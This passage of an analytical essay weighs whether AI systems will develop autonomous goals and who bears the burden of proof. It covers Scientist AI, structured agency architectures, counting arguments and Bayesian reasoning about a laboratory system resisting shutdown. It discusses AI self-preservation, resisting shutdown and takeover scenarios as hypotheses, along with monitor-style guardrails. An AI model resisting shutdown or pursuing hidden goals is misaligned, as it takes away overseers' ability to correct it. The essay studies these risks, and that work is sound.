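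This result depends largely on assuming that the systems are independent. Laboratories train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their systems may share flaws. If all fifty systems were certain to turn out alike, the chance of at least one having autonomous goals would be only 2%.

In the dispute about AI, the main uncertainty is how strongly ordinary training tends to produce goals, a cause common to all the systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produces goals in one system out of five, and a 90% chance that it never does. Each system still has a 2% chance of autonomous goals, but the chance that at least one of the fifty has them is now about 10%. If any do, though, about ten probably will at once, which could be much harder to deal with than one.

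Whether the pessimist or the optimist seems to bear the burden therefore depends on the question. If the question is what somebody could build, both existence claims are fairly easy to accept. Drexler agrees that people could deliberately build an AI that behaves in the ways his opponents fear, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a benevolent superintelligence is possible. If the question is what people will build, both sides are making predictions and need evidence about how AI development works. The head of the laboratory can accept both existence claims without learning whether her own system will stop when she tells it to.

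### Structured agency architectures

Drexler proposes that a capable system could stay steerable if models and people divided the work as they do in the month-long research project. He calls this a "structured agency architecture". He would limit the authority and resources of the models that act, but not their intelligence. He thinks smarter models would be better in every role, up to superintelligence. He also thinks getting such a system to accept correction isn't a problem when its plans include their own continual revision.

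The human organisations he takes as his model are good evidence that the structure works, but weaker evidence that it works without goals, because everyone in them has goals and self-regard. A shipyard, for example, shows that managers can direct people who have ambitions of their own, which supports the claim that a capable system can be steerable.

Organisations also fail when the people who do the work control the people who check it. The trader who ruined Barings Bank in 1995 also ran the office that recorded his trades, which helped him hide his losses. A structured architecture would separate these jobs, but the models that check a plan might share the faults of the models that carry it out if both came from the same training. Drexler says his essay does not work out the details for different scales or failures. His sketch is plausible, but to show that it works at superhuman levels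 of ability, someone would have to build it or at least analyse it in much more detail.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and proposed a capable system without goals, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. They think an AI agent becomes dangerous only when it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals, so they want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and greatly restrict the ability to act.

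The system would have a world model, which would propose theories about what causes what, and an inference machine, which would use these theories to answer questions. Given a question and a possible answer, the system would return the probability that the answer is right. It would keep no memory between questions. Given its data and starting assumptions, each answer has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose a reply for its effect on the world. Real training only approximates this, and much of the research plan deals with the remaining errors.

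Bengio agrees with the pessimists about ordinary training methods. He and his colleagues expect that training on human text leads models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, and that rewarding models for the effects of their answers makes the problem worse. This is why they propose a different kind of system. So a person can accept Drexler's existence claim and still think that AI will have dangerous goals by default.

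Scientist AI would still learn from human writing, but its training data would separate what people said from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this, and the system would have to judge separately whether the product is safe. Similarly, if a character in a novel begs for her life, the system should learn to explain why someone would write that, rather than to beg for its own life.

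*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a further condition that training must never reward the predictor for what its answers bring about. Developers may not even choose between saved versions based on what happened after release. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, just as a weather forecaster can know that her snow warning will empty the shops without issuing it for that reason.

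Bengio and colleagues then try to show that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They count a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the risk of some specified harm above a limit, even with a safety filter in place. Their main theorem can be written as

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The possible predictors are grouped by how far each misses the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, because after training no group has a dangerous share above C × R, so the average over all the groups can't be above it either. The hard part is showing that C and R are small,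 and nobody can directly compute either in practice.

They argue that R should be small because serious harm requires many wrong judgements that fit together. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a hundred users come to serious harm only if it misjudges a hundred replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

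Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. The independence assumption matters as much here as it did with the fifty laboratories, because a single blind spot, such as a tendency to underestimate slow harms, could cause most of the 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers look for dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but such a search could not prove the claim.

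This is a much more detailed answer to the existence question than Drexler's, but it covers only harm from goals hidden in the predictor itself, not ordinary mistakes or misuse of a sound predictor. It also leaves open whether several such predictors would be safe together. Bengio and colleagues admit that they have not entirely ruled out a goal-seeking process inside the network that gives sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter. They specify what the method for relabelling human text must achieve, but they have not completed it and leave much of the testing to future work.

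### What people have built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Around its launch, he said it was "theoretically possible to imagine machines that have no self" and no goals for themselves, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

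Some of that money has since arrived. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The organisation will use the funding to hire researchers and secure computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In July, it had published its safety argument, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a new mathematical framework. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's enthusiastic article *How to keep AI in check?*

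Scientist AI is a well-funded design with a safety proof that depends on untested assumptions. It already somewhat challenges the claim that a capable system without goals is impossible. Lycan's rule suggests that anyone who makes this claim must argue for it, and they can now look for the step in the design that fails. But Drexler's existence claim requires a design that works, and a working system with high general ability would be far better evidence than a plan for one.

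### What people can build and what they will build

Even a working Scientist AI would not show what ordinary development produces. Engineers in the 1920s knew that adding ethanol to petrol could stop engines from knocking, but oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades. The people who predicted lead pollution were right, even though ethanol was an alternative.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)* suggests similar trouble here, because most approaches that aim for safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart considerably from the standard recipe for leading models. The long-term form of Scientist AI would require developers to train the world model and the inference machine from scratch. A company with a successful recipe would need a strong reason to switch.

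Bengio and colleagues also propose a cheaper short-term plan: adapting an existing leading model to estimate the risks of other systems' actions. But that model would already have learned from human text and perhaps through reinforcement learning, so they expect much stronger guarantees from training a new one. The system that is easier to build would therefore be weaker evidence against the prediction that every capable AI will have goals and self-regard.

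Drexler thinks that building a single autonomous agent would be useless or worse, given the better options. He may be right about what people should build, but Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies are trying to build general agents that plan and act on their own across almost every task people can do. Drexler would have to show that developers will choose the alternatives, and showing that the alternatives are well designed is only part of that.

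Developers could also put a predictor without goals inside a system that has them. The safety argument for Scientist AI covers only the predictor. Someone could repeatedly ask the predictor which of a thousand actions would probably earn the most money, and carry out that action each time. The whole system would pursue a goal, though not an autonomous one, because a person would have assigned it. The system could still do a great deal of damage if that person chose the goal badly.

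A safer combination is to have the predictor supervise an agent. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch and a predictor that estimates what would happen. This is the best use of the existence claim against a pessimist who thinks one dangerous system is enough, because a safe system might help stop a dangerous one even though it cannot prove that nobody will build one. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. It also works only on systems whose operators install it. If forty of the fifty laboratories had perfect guardrails, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one of the other ten systems had autonomous goals, again assuming independence.

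## The case for putting the burden on those who expect AI to be safe by default

Some people think the burden of proof falls on those who expect AI to be safe by default. They argue that only a very particular kind of powerful AI would leave people unharmed, and that most of the alternatives engineers might build would be bad. Anyone who expects a good outcome should therefore explain what will bring it about. On this view, the head of a laboratory should ask those who think her system will be safe to explain why, rather than ask those who predict trouble to prove it.

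"Safe by default" can mean that AI will be safe even if nobody tries to make it safe, or that it will be safe given the precautions companies ordinarily take. Cars without brakes would be deadly, but manufacturers ordinarily fit brakes. In her appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, denied even the second, more modest claim. She expected that if companies kept training more powerful agents on varied tasks, using human feedback and automated rewards, AI would eventually take over, even if the companies tested for unintended behaviour and changed the training to remove it. She didn't think this was inevitable, because people might become worried enough to switch to another strategy. She wrote that criticism of her conceptual arguments was the main thing that could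 change her mind, which leaves it to those who expect AI to be safe to show what is wrong with those arguments.

### Minds and unseen planets

A comment under *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argues that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that AI will be fine by default. The commenter's analogy is the Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way that is farthest from Earth. Nobody has seen its surface, but anyone can be very confident that its map doesn't match Earth's. The commenter grants that planets don't get their surfaces at random, and that the only Earth-sized planet anyone has observed closely has exactly that map, but thinks these facts hardly matter because one map is such a small part of all the possible maps. The commenter thinks the same reasoning applies to minds.

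The argument has four steps:

1. Highly intelligent minds could have a vast number of different goals.
2. Only a small share of those goals would leave people unharmed.
3. Nobody knows enough about future AI to say that its goals will fall within that small share.
4. People should therefore expect AI to do harm until someone gives them a reason to expect otherwise.

The orthogonality thesis supports the claim that many goals are possible. The commenter argues that few of them are harmless because whenever people have spelled out a goal for a superintelligence in detail, it has turned out to be one that would probably end in catastrophe, even when they tried hard to think of a harmless one. For example, a machine given the goal "Place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" and trying to be as certain as possible of success might keep checking the strawberry forever, and it might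 not let anyone eat it.

The commenter uses a game with a many-sided loaded die to show how someone can reason from ignorance. A newcomer first thinks that one symbol brings disaster, then learns that every symbol except one does. She should become much more worried, even though she doesn't know how the die is loaded. This reasoning holds if she has no idea which symbols the die favours, because she can then only go by how many of them are bad.

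The commenter also recalls that the argument was meant for people who believed that a smart enough AI would work out what was right and do it, or that AI would hurt nobody unless it hated them or someone had programmed it to kill. Another participant in the discussion says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about AI, once dismissed the problem because he thought that moral truths would motivate any mind that learned them. The argument is a good answer to these beliefs because it describes minds that are intelligent and harmful without being hateful. Ngo agrees that it was valuable, but he thinks its supporters went too quickly from "other people are wrong" to "arguments for AI risk are right".

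The planet example works because nothing pushes distant planets towards Earth's coastlines. The same reasoning would fail for a planet's shape. Spheres are a tiny fraction of the shapes that much rock could in principle form, but we can still be confident that an unseen planet is round, because gravity pulls anything so large into a ball. Ngo borrows a similar example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Almost all the possible ways to put a car together leave out the steering wheel, but we can't infer much from this about the cars people actually build. *Counting arguments and AI*, a blog post that criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that such reasoning would also rule out a phone's autocorrect, which works even though it could never check every possible correction.

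The commenter replies that asking what is typical is often useful, even though few things are random draws. Scrambled eggs could unscramble themselves, but nobody expects it, because so few of the eggs' possible states lead to that. But physicists have a well-tested explanation of why a frying pan doesn't push eggs into those rare states, whereas people designed AI training to find rare states. Hardly any setting of a network's parameters produces good English, for example, and training finds one that does. We therefore need to study training, rather than count the possibilities, to learn whether it will also find harmless goals.

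### How to count minds

Even the claim that most possible minds are dangerous depends on how one counts them. Suppose a company trains a robot to fetch things. The robot might end up with a bounded goal, which it can complete, or an unbounded one, which it can always pursue further. If there are a thousand kinds of object, and each unbounded goal is to get as many as possible of one kind, then there are a thousand unbounded goals. If "fetch what you are asked for, then stop" counts as one bounded goal, 99.9% of the possible goals are unbounded.

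Someone else might count "fetch one strawberry, then stop" and "fetch two strawberries, then stop" as different goals, and go on to a hundred for each kind of object. There are now 100,000 bounded goals, and only about 1% of the total are unbounded, even though the robot hasn't changed. Since either list could go on forever, someone could get almost any percentage by adding goals to one or the other.

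Ngo makes a related objection, that the phrase "vast majority" leaves out bounded goals. He first said that Bostrom had claimed only "a wide range" of goals, but corrected himself because Bostrom also writes "almost all" in the paragraph before.

Even if everyone agreed on how to count, training could still favour some goals over others. Let N_b be the number of bounded goals and N_u the number of unbounded ones. Let r be how many times more likely training is to produce any particular bounded goal than any particular unbounded one. The probability of getting a bounded goal is then

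P(bounded) = r·N_b / (r·N_b + N_u)

Suppose there are 10 bounded goals and 990 unbounded ones. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, r is 1 and the robot has a 1% chance of a bounded goal. If training makes each bounded goal a thousand times more likely than each unbounded one, the chance rises to about 91%. If it makes each unbounded goal a thousand times more likely than each bounded one, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. The argument from possible minds is about N_b and N_u, but the chance of a bounded goal depends just as much on r.

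People who don't know r tend to compare AI to something whose history they do know. Ngo points to earlier technology, where "we build things that do what we want". The commenter replies that AI could equally be like a new invasive species, which displaces the old ones, or like the side effects of new technology. Most new technologies have done things that their inventors did not intend, and an AI that makes paperclips as intended could do so too. The commenter calls this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis", and thinks people should engage in it when they know very little. It is a reasonable way to start, but either side can keep answering with another comparison.

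Ngo restates instrumental convergence more usefully, as the claim that a wide range of training environments would lead an AI to pursue certain goals, such as self-preservation. The AI might value these goals for their own sake or as means to something else. Researchers could test this claim by training systems in many environments and observing what they do, but nobody can run such a test on the set of all possible minds.

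Ngo also asks whether developers can choose a system's goals separately from its intelligence. They can with some simple search programs; for example, reversing the scores in a game-playing program produces one that is very good at losing. It is harder when one training process produces both, because training on a very simple goal might never produce intelligence, and limited data might make some goals impossible to teach. A company that first trains a model on huge amounts of text and then shapes its goals with further training might come closer to separating them. Ngo regards this as an open empirical question. The more control the further training gives, the better the optimist can explain how developers would reach a small region of harmless goals.

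### Whether the argument is circular

Ngo also thinks that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Researchers have good reason to believe that an agent with unbounded, large-scale goals would seek resources and protect itself. But they don't understand the range of possible goals well enough to say that nearly all of them lead to disaster. In his view, people who say so have assumed that goals are normally unbounded and consequentialist, meaning that the agent judges everything by its results, and then conclude that any other kind of goal is hard to get.

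He offers himself as a counterexample. He is a general intelligence, and without causing a catastrophe he can put a strawberry on a plate and do nothing else. He thinks the failed attempts show that nobody knows how to write this goal as a simple formula for a superintelligence to maximise safely. But nobody knows how to give a general AI any simple formula as its goal, so he sees no reason to treat such goals as normal.

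The commenter replies with a story in which Ngo wakes up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet. The aliens have made him smarter and faster than they are, and they tell him to put a strawberry on a plate. He notices that he could easily kill them, take over their computer and rescue his friends on Earth. The commenter asks, "Do you put the strawberry on the plate?" and answers, "No." Ngo's good behaviour on Earth may therefore show only that he shares other people's values, or that he lacks the power to do much damage.

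This is a fair warning against treating a weak and friendly creature as a model for a strong and strange one. But the Ngo in the story refuses because he already has a home, friends and a life he wants back. The aliens' mistake was to put a creature with its own goals into their machine. A robot without such goals would have no reason to leave the berry where it was, and the story gives no reason to think that a trained AI would have them. So the reply does not remove the circularity.

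The commenter doesn't think the argument is circular, but admits that Ngo may well be right. Ngo says a further argument could repair it by showing why intelligent agents tend to have unbounded, consequentialist goals. Some people think theorems about coherent preferences show this, but Ngo says nobody has answered the critics of those theorems.

The charge of circularity also doesn't show that bounded goals are the default. Ngo accepts that the old arguments gave people good reason to worry more about AI. He objects to how much more some of them worried, especially to Yudkowsky's view that the default course has almost no chance of success. When asked, the commenter gave a 50% chance that people had worried too much. The commenter even welcomes a move away from arguing about burdens of proof, comparing it to geologists learning how continents drift so they can say which maps are likely,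 but expects the geologists to confirm what everyone already believed.

### Which claims are bold

In the comments under his *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo also argued about the burden of proof with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about long-term AI risks. Dai had collected about thirty ways in which advanced AI could turn out badly. He thought they were largely separate, so avoiding one would still leave the others.

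The length of the list didn't impress Ngo. He wrote that almost all arguments are bad, especially those about the future, because describing it requires new concepts. He held that an argument deserves even moderate confidence only after people have worked hard to find its faults, and he thought few of Dai's had been tested this way. He suspected that the few well-examined arguments for danger were making the others look better than they were. He also asked whether each of Dai's arguments would convince someone who knew that the famous ones were false. Dai replied that he had written many of them with that case in mind, and Ngo withdrew the question.

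Dai suggested that the disagreement came down to priors and the burden of proof, and Ngo agreed. Ngo said the burden is on whoever proposes a way for the world to end. He took Dai to be claiming that AI would be more dangerous than anything in history even if it did what its users intended. He called this "an incredibly bold claim" that needed correspondingly strong support.

Dai argued that AI smarter than people would be more powerful than anything the world has seen, and that civilisation's capacity to damage itself has grown with its power. His examples were the two world wars, the risks of nuclear war and man-made pandemics, and climate change. He didn't think his claim was bold, because he was "just extrapolating a clear trend". No single technical solution could have removed those earlier dangers, so he saw no reason to expect that making AI do what its users intend would be enough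 to remove the danger from AI.

He then compared Ngo to an imaginary person before the nuclear age who thinks nuclear weapons are unlikely to increase the risk of global devastation. This person argues that nothing so dangerous has ever existed, and that everyone will work to prevent devastation because nobody wants it. The person thinks the only danger supported by a proper argument is that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and so recommends building only bombs that can't do that.

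The analogy shows that the lack of a precedent and a general wish to survive are poor reasons for confidence. It also shows how someone can deal with the one danger that has a detailed theory and miss the larger one. But Dai chose his example knowing how it turned out. He could instead have chosen the early experiments that moved genes between organisms, which alarmed biologists so much in 1974 that they called for a pause. They relaxed their rules over the following years as the feared disasters did not happen. A fair test of the trend would have to include the technologies that proved safer than people feared.

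Much of the dispute arises because Dai and Ngo are discussing different kinds of claims. Dai's trend supports the general claim that more powerful technology brings more danger. It gives much less support to any single item on his list, and each item needs the scrutiny that Ngo asks for. Similarly, an insurer can predict more house fires in a dry summer without knowing which houses will burn or how, but if he says that a particular toaster will burn down a particular house, he has to explain what is wrong with the toaster. Ngo's doubts about the items do not refute the general claim, because it does not depend on them.

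They also disagreed about how far the default should include people's efforts to protect themselves. Ngo thought people would do more about AI as the problem became obvious. Dai asked whether the COVID-19 pandemic, then in its first months, hadn't made Ngo more pessimistic. Ngo said it had made him slightly more optimistic, because several countries were coping well and democracies had been willing to shut down their economies. Dai answered that many people were still dying unnecessarily. If people's responses typically remove only part of every risk, the largest risks will still be the largest afterward.

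*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues from five "axioms" that disaster is the ordinary expectation and safety the extreme one. The axioms are that AI keeps getting better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, resources are finite, and people can't stop an AI that is smarter than they are. One reader replied that everybody thinks their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever make an extraordinary claim. The same reader noted that the step from finite resources to conflict assumes something about what AI wants, which is close to the circularity Ngo complained of. Another reader pointed out that people won't buy a product that doesn't respond to their wishes, so companies already align their AI well enough to sell it. Whether this will continue depends partly on whether superintelligence arrives gradually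 or suddenly.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* says it is extraordinary to believe that today's methods will lead to general intelligence at all. It accepts that language models contain no hidden schemer, but takes this as a sign that they are not on the way to general intelligence, rather than that general intelligence will be safe. This makes the prediction that general intelligence will have its own goals too hard to refute, as would raising the required level of generality whenever someone produced a capable system without goals.

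Ngo, Dai and the two posts all use "bold" or "extraordinary" for claims the writer already considers improbable. The head of the laboratory can infer the writer's prior from the word, but it gives her no reason to share that prior.

### Safety and the absence of goals

"AI will be safe by default" and "AI will lack autonomous goals" are different claims, and either could be true without the other. A system that corrected the spelling in every document it opened, whether or not anyone had asked, would have an autonomous goal but do little or no harm. A system with no goals of its own could still give a terrorist accurate instructions or misjudge the dose of a drug.

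Dai made a similar point to Ngo. He thought that most kinds of advanced AI were probably unsafe, "not just highly agentic ones", so he saw no reason to call a system safer merely because it was less agentic. One of his thirty worries was that AI would make very large organisations much easier to run. Ngo observed that if all the AI systems in such an organisation obeyed the same person, their obedience would in effect make that person a dictator.

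Ngo still expected less agency to mean less risk, other things being equal, because the main arguments for danger depend on agency. That is reasonable, so evidence against autonomous goals is also some evidence for safety, though perhaps not much. Suppose the doubter is 90% sure that her laboratory's system has no autonomous goals, and the chance of serious harm is 10% if she is right, through misuse or mistakes, and 50% if she is wrong. The total chance of harm is then 14%, and 9 of those 14 percentage points come from the case in which she is right.

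Someone who says that AI will be safe by default therefore has more to defend than Drexler, because that claim has to cover misuse, mistakes and bad goals. Drexler does not make it. He worries about systems bred to please people, and his argument about evolution does not show that AI will be safe. The planet argument challenges people who expect a good outcome, and they could answer it by explaining how training and oversight will produce one. It does not require Drexler to prove that AI will want nothing. Even a proof that AI is unsafe by default would not show that it will have goals of its own.

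Counting possibilities can even favour the doubter when the question is whether AI will have goals at all. The planet argument starts from minds that already have goals and is about which of those goals are harmless. But nearly all possible computer programs crash or do nothing of interest, and those programs certainly have no goals. The predictor will answer, fairly, that nearly all of them are useless too and that he is talking only about capable programs. He then has to show that capable programs usually have goals.

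## Replacing the burden with probabilities and stakes

Some people would replace the burden of proof with two questions for each side: how likely did it find the claim before looking at the latest evidence, and how likely would the claim have to be before anyone should act on it? Someone who says "the burden is on you" may mean that the other person's claim is improbable before considering that evidence, or that acting on it would have too many downsides. These objections need different replies. Ngo and Dai argued about which of them was making the bold claim, then agreed that they had different priors, so they at least knew what to discuss.

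The two questions are easier to answer about a specific claim, such as that the laboratory's system will resist shutdown in the middle of its month-long project. This is narrower than the claim that the system has goals of its own, but it is the one that matters when the head of the laboratory decides what to do about the off switch.

### Where people start

Ben Garfinkel observed in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who discuss the dangers of AI start from very different estimates of the risk. Some seem to start near 50% and ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as if only evidence could bring their estimate down. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and want arguments for raising their estimate. He was writing about the risk of a permanent disaster for humanity, but people who argue about goals differ in the same way. The predictor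 wants evidence that the system will stop, while the doubter wants evidence of the opposite.

Garfinkel thinks the starting point matters a lot when a risk is hard to analyse, because the evidence then changes people's views so little. Climate scientists have models they have some reason to trust, and records of how past changes in temperature affected living things. For AI, he lists loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous concepts, the single case of human evolution, and the behaviour of present systems that may be very unlike later ones. His example of a present system was a program that plays video games, so people have more evidence now. He also finds it unclear how anyone should choose a prior in such a case, and even a bit unclear what "prior" means. He is therefore not surprised that estimates of the risk vary so widely.

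He also thinks a person can reasonably worry about AI while expecting that a clearer understanding would make her worry less. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and sees a 90% chance that better understanding would bring her estimate down to 1%. She must then expect it to rise to 91% in the other 10% of cases, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%. If she expects her estimate to fall on average, she should lower it now. So a doubter who tells her that her worry will probably prove needless may be right, but has given her no reason to change her estimate.

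### How evidence moves the starting point

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence E should move someone. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is

odds after = odds before × P(E if the claim is true) / P(E if the claim is false)

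Suppose the laboratory builds several smaller versions of its system and shuts them down in the middle of their projects, and they all stop immediately. The predictor and the doubter agree that this result is three times as likely if the full system won't resist as if it will. Both should therefore divide their odds that it will resist by three. The doubter started at 5%, so her odds fall from 1:19 to 1:57, or about 1.7%. The predictor started at 50%, so his odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, or 25%.

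They have seen the same tests, agreed on how strong the evidence was and made no mistakes, yet he still thinks resistance is about fifteen times as likely as she does. More evidence would bring them closer. Two independent results of this strength would lower her estimate to below 1%, and it would take five to do the same to his. But shutting down five copies of one model would not count as five independent results, because the copies would probably behave alike.

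Neither of them has to accept the factor of three. The predictor might say that a system clever enough to resist would avoid resisting in a test. The test results would then be much the same whether or not the claim was true, and his estimate would stay near 50%. The doubter might say that the small systems are so similar to the large one that the result is twenty times more likely if the large one won't resist than if it will, which would lower her estimate to about 0.3%. Researchers can investigate both claims, for example by checking whether the small systems can tell a test from ordinary use.

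People can argue about priors too. The doubter can point out that computer programs have rarely resisted shutdown, and the predictor can answer that few earlier programs learned from human writing or trained on long tasks. Both still have to give reasons when they talk about priors instead of burdens.

### How sure one must be before acting

The head of the laboratory may have to decide before the two of them agree. She could fit a separate off switch that cuts the power whatever the system does, at the price of a short delay. Let C₁ be the cost of this precaution if it turns out to be needless, let C₂ be how much worse off she would be for having omitted it when she needed it, and let p be the probability that the system will resist. If she fits the switch, her expected loss is (1 − p) × C₁. If she does not, it is p × C₂. She should therefore fit it when

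p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If the losses are 1 and 99, the threshold is 1%. The predictor puts the probability at 25% and the doubter at 1.7%, so both should want the switch, even though the doubter is more than 98% sure that the system would have stopped anyway.

Suppose the head could instead take a more burdensome precaution and suspend the whole programme for a year. Suspending needlessly would do 10 units of harm, and failing to suspend when it was needed would do 90. The threshold is now 10%, and the two of them disagree again.

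| | Before the tests | After the tests | Fit a separate switch (threshold 1%) | Suspend the programme (threshold 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 5% | 1.7% | Yes | No |
| Predictor | 50% | 25% | Yes | Yes |

Each side can now see what it would have to dispute. To justify leaving out the switch, the doubter could argue that her prior should have been below about 2.9%, that the test result was more than about five times as likely if the system won't resist as if it will, or that omitting a needed switch would be less than 57 times as bad as fitting an unneeded one. To get the programme suspended, the predictor would have to persuade the head to start at a probability of 25% or higher, give the tests less weight, or judge the stakes differently.

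The formula assumes that the precaution works. Costs of 1 and 99 describe a switch that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. If the switch had only a one in ten chance of stopping a system that resisted, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the doubter could reasonably reject it. Someone who opposes a precaution may therefore agree with the predictor about AI but think that the precaution won't help.

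### Small probabilities and very large stakes

As C₂ grows, the threshold falls. If the possible loss is human extinction, somebody could set C₂ at a billion times C₁, and a probability of one in a billion would then justify the precaution. The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad disagree about how much such reasoning can establish.

Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so a 99% credible model on which little is at stake should not reassure anyone. He was writing about longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In particular, he discussed the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low, so humanity can expect an enormous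 future if it survives the next few centuries.

He draws on a point Ord and colleagues made in 2010. When a calculation gives a tiny probability for a disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. Suppose an engineer works out that the laboratory's system has a one in a million chance of resisting shutdown. If there is a 1% chance that her analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 5% chance that the system would resist in that case, the overall probability is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times her figure. A doubter who claims a very low probability therefore has to be very sure of her method as well as her answer.

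In December 2025, Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to people who answer criticism of an implausible claim by assigning it a small but not negligible probability, without new evidence, and then relying on the size of the stakes to make it matter. Anyone can do this, he says, because there is no end to the claims people can invent. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, but there might equally be a god who punishes believers, or only the believers who aren't called Carol. Thorstad adds a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

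Thorstad thinks very low probabilities are normal for strong claims about the distant future, because many such claims compete and they can't all be true. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support the largest estimates combine several of these claims. In these versions, the risk of extinction is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays there for a million years or longer. Thorstad does not find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%. He also warns that people can't use the gambit repeatedly, because someone who needs three independent claims and gives each 1% is left with a combined probability of one in a million.

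Yetter Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and his numbers were illustrations for readers who roughly shared his priors. His post had made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels out the high stakes, and he found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. He also complained that Thorstad's earlier paper had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" as though this were enough to undermine the longtermist case.

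Yetter Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough, for the same reason that the doubter should accept the switch from the burden of proof to probabilities and stakes. But Thorstad is also right that a probability needs support, which large stakes can't provide. They still disagree about how likely one particular hypothesis is, and they can settle that only by arguing about the hypothesis.

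The same difficulty could come up in the laboratory. A third member of staff might say that fitting the switch will turn the system against its owners, and that it would otherwise have stayed docile. Nobody can rule this out, so if the head acted on every danger she couldn't rule out, she would have to fit the switch and also not fit it. She has to ask which danger is more likely. The predictor can at least describe how training on long tasks might teach a system to keep itself running, and nobody has offered as much for the time of carols. Whether that puts the probability of resistance above 1% depends on how often training has this effect.

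### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Thorstad criticises people who reach an alarming conclusion too easily, and the blogger Scott Alexander makes the same criticism of people who reach a reassuring one. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes people who reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels. Cowen thought that extinction from AI was a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and that we should go ahead with AI.

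Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they shouldn't conclude that it was harmless. He looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind and considers three.

- Disasters that kill everyone are very rare, so we should assume that AI won't be one. But the rate depends on the comparison. Alexander can cite about a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity, or about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor.
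- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But nobody has made sure that the outcomes are equally likely or equally specific. The aliens might want to study us, or they might have a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years, and these don't deserve the same probability.
- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so we should treat the chance as zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors found no studies on whether the virus could spread between people, told the public there was "no evidence" that it could, and turned out to be wrong.

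He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he agreed with Cowen that humanity would probably survive, but he objected to Cowen's reasoning.

The doubter in the laboratory would commit the same fallacy if she rejected the comparison with animals and concluded from this alone that the system will stop when told. The predictor makes the opposite mistake if he says that nobody understands these systems, so they will resist.

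Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is less convincing. He says that if someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", we should answer 50%, because both words are meaningless to us. But we know just as little about whether bloxors are mimsy, or whether they are both greeblic and mimsy. We can give all three statements a probability of 50% only if we are sure that bloxors are either both greeblic and mimsy or neither. The co-occurrence claim also has two parts, autonomous goals and self-regard. Someone who gives each part 50% out of ignorance can give both together 50% only if he thinks they always go together, which is a substantial claim about AI. If he thought they were independent, he would have to say 25%.

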